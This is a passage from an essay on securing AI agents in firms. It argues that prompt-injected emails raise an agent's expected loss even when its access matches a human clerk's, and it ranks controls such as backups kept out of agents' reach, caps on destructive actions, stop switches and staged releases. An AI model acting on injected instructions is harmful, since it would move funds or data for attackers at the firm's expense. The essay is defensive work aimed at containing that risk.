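Cosgrove (2026) argues in *AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it* that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. Much of the evidence supports this. The attackers at Stryker and ConnectWise used excessive or shared authority that would have been dangerous even without agents. Surapani and colleagues also say that none of the security principles in their review is new.

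But inherited access can become riskier even if its scope stays the same. Suppose the clerk can reach accounts worth $50,000, and there is a 1% chance each year that a fraudster tricks her into giving them away. The expected loss is $500 a year. She then gives an agent the same access. The agent resists 99.9% of injected emails but receives 100 of them a year. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, and the expected loss through the agent is about $4,800 a year.

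A permissions audit would show no change, because the agent can access only what the clerk can. But in the expected-loss formula, p(v) has risen while D(v) is the same. Influence between agents can also increase the reach, and the audit would miss that too.

Reducing the accounts within reach to $5,000 is still a sensible first step, as Cosgrove's view implies, because it cuts both losses by 90%. But the agent remains almost ten times as risky as the clerk, so the firm also needs limits designed for a program that strangers can write to.

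### Is central control safer?

A company with one console can install a security fix everywhere in minutes and cut off an attacker with one command. Salesloft and Salesforce closed hundreds of organisations' connections to Drift this way. Dividing control among ten consoles slows such a response and increases the chance that someone misses one.

Central control also spreads mistakes quickly. InfoQ (2026) reports that the changes behind Cloudflare's two outages were meant to improve security or bot detection, and reached hundreds of data centres almost immediately. The first outage disrupted traffic for about two hours and ten minutes, and the second affected about 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for 25 minutes.

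Suppose a firm releases each fix to ten equal groups of agents, one group an hour. If a fix is faulty and someone notices within the first hour, only 10% of the agents are affected. The last group gets the fix nine hours after the first, which can matter when attackers are already using a flaw, so the firm needs a faster route for emergencies. But many delays are far longer and have nothing to do with staged release. In October 2026, attackers were still using a Check Point flaw for which a fix had been available since July.

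Revoking access does not require the same central authority as making changes. Slack built a control that moves traffic out of a failing zone, aiming to remove as much as possible within five minutes. The control does not depend on any equipment in that zone, and staff can send back as little as 1% of the traffic to test whether the zone has recovered. A firm could build a similar switch to stop one cell of agents or all of them, using a credential that can only cancel access tokens.

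The switch has to work when other systems are down. Cloudflare protects its internal systems with its own products, so a failure of its network could lock out the engineers trying to repair it. The company has since built backup ways of authorising access to 18 important services, and more than 200 staff practised using them in April 2026. These backup routes need strong protection, because an attacker could use them too.

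The objection therefore holds for stopping agents and installing urgent fixes, which a firm should be able to do from one place. It does not justify letting one account read every file, issue every token or wipe every laptop.

### What to do first

Few organisations can adopt all of these measures at once, so the order below starts with those that prevent irreversible harm for relatively little work. This order is a matter of judgement, and a company whose agents handle payments might begin with the second measure.

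1. **Put backups out of the agents' reach.** In the case Jarmak reports, the same credentials opened the live database and its backups.
2. **Cap destructive actions and payments at the tools.** Stryker's attackers wiped more than 400 devices a minute. The cap should cover all agents together, and a person should approve anything above it.
3. **Replace shared, lasting tokens and delete unused ones.** The Drift thefts show what an attacker can do with a store of them. The firm should also remove keys and passwords from files that agents can read.
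4. **Build a stop control and test it.** Binance suspended withdrawals, but its thieves kept moving money by another route. The control has to work at the tools and the broker.
5. **Block outgoing connections that an agent does not need.** CISA agreed that this would have neutralised the SolarWinds backdoor. Agents with fixed, internal jobs are the easiest place to start.
6. **Release new models, prompts and plugins in stages.** CrowdStrike's faulty update disabled 8.5 million machines because it went to everyone at once.
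7. **Give routine tasks their own scopes.** ConnectWise's backup application had write access even while it was only copying data. Refunds, password resets and other jobs that start from a form should come first.
8. **Divide the agents and their broker into cells.** Separate management probably protected Viasat's government customers at KA-SAT. This comes last because of the work involved in dividing an existing system. A firm that is only starting to use agents should do it much earlier, and AWS advises running more than one cell from the first day.
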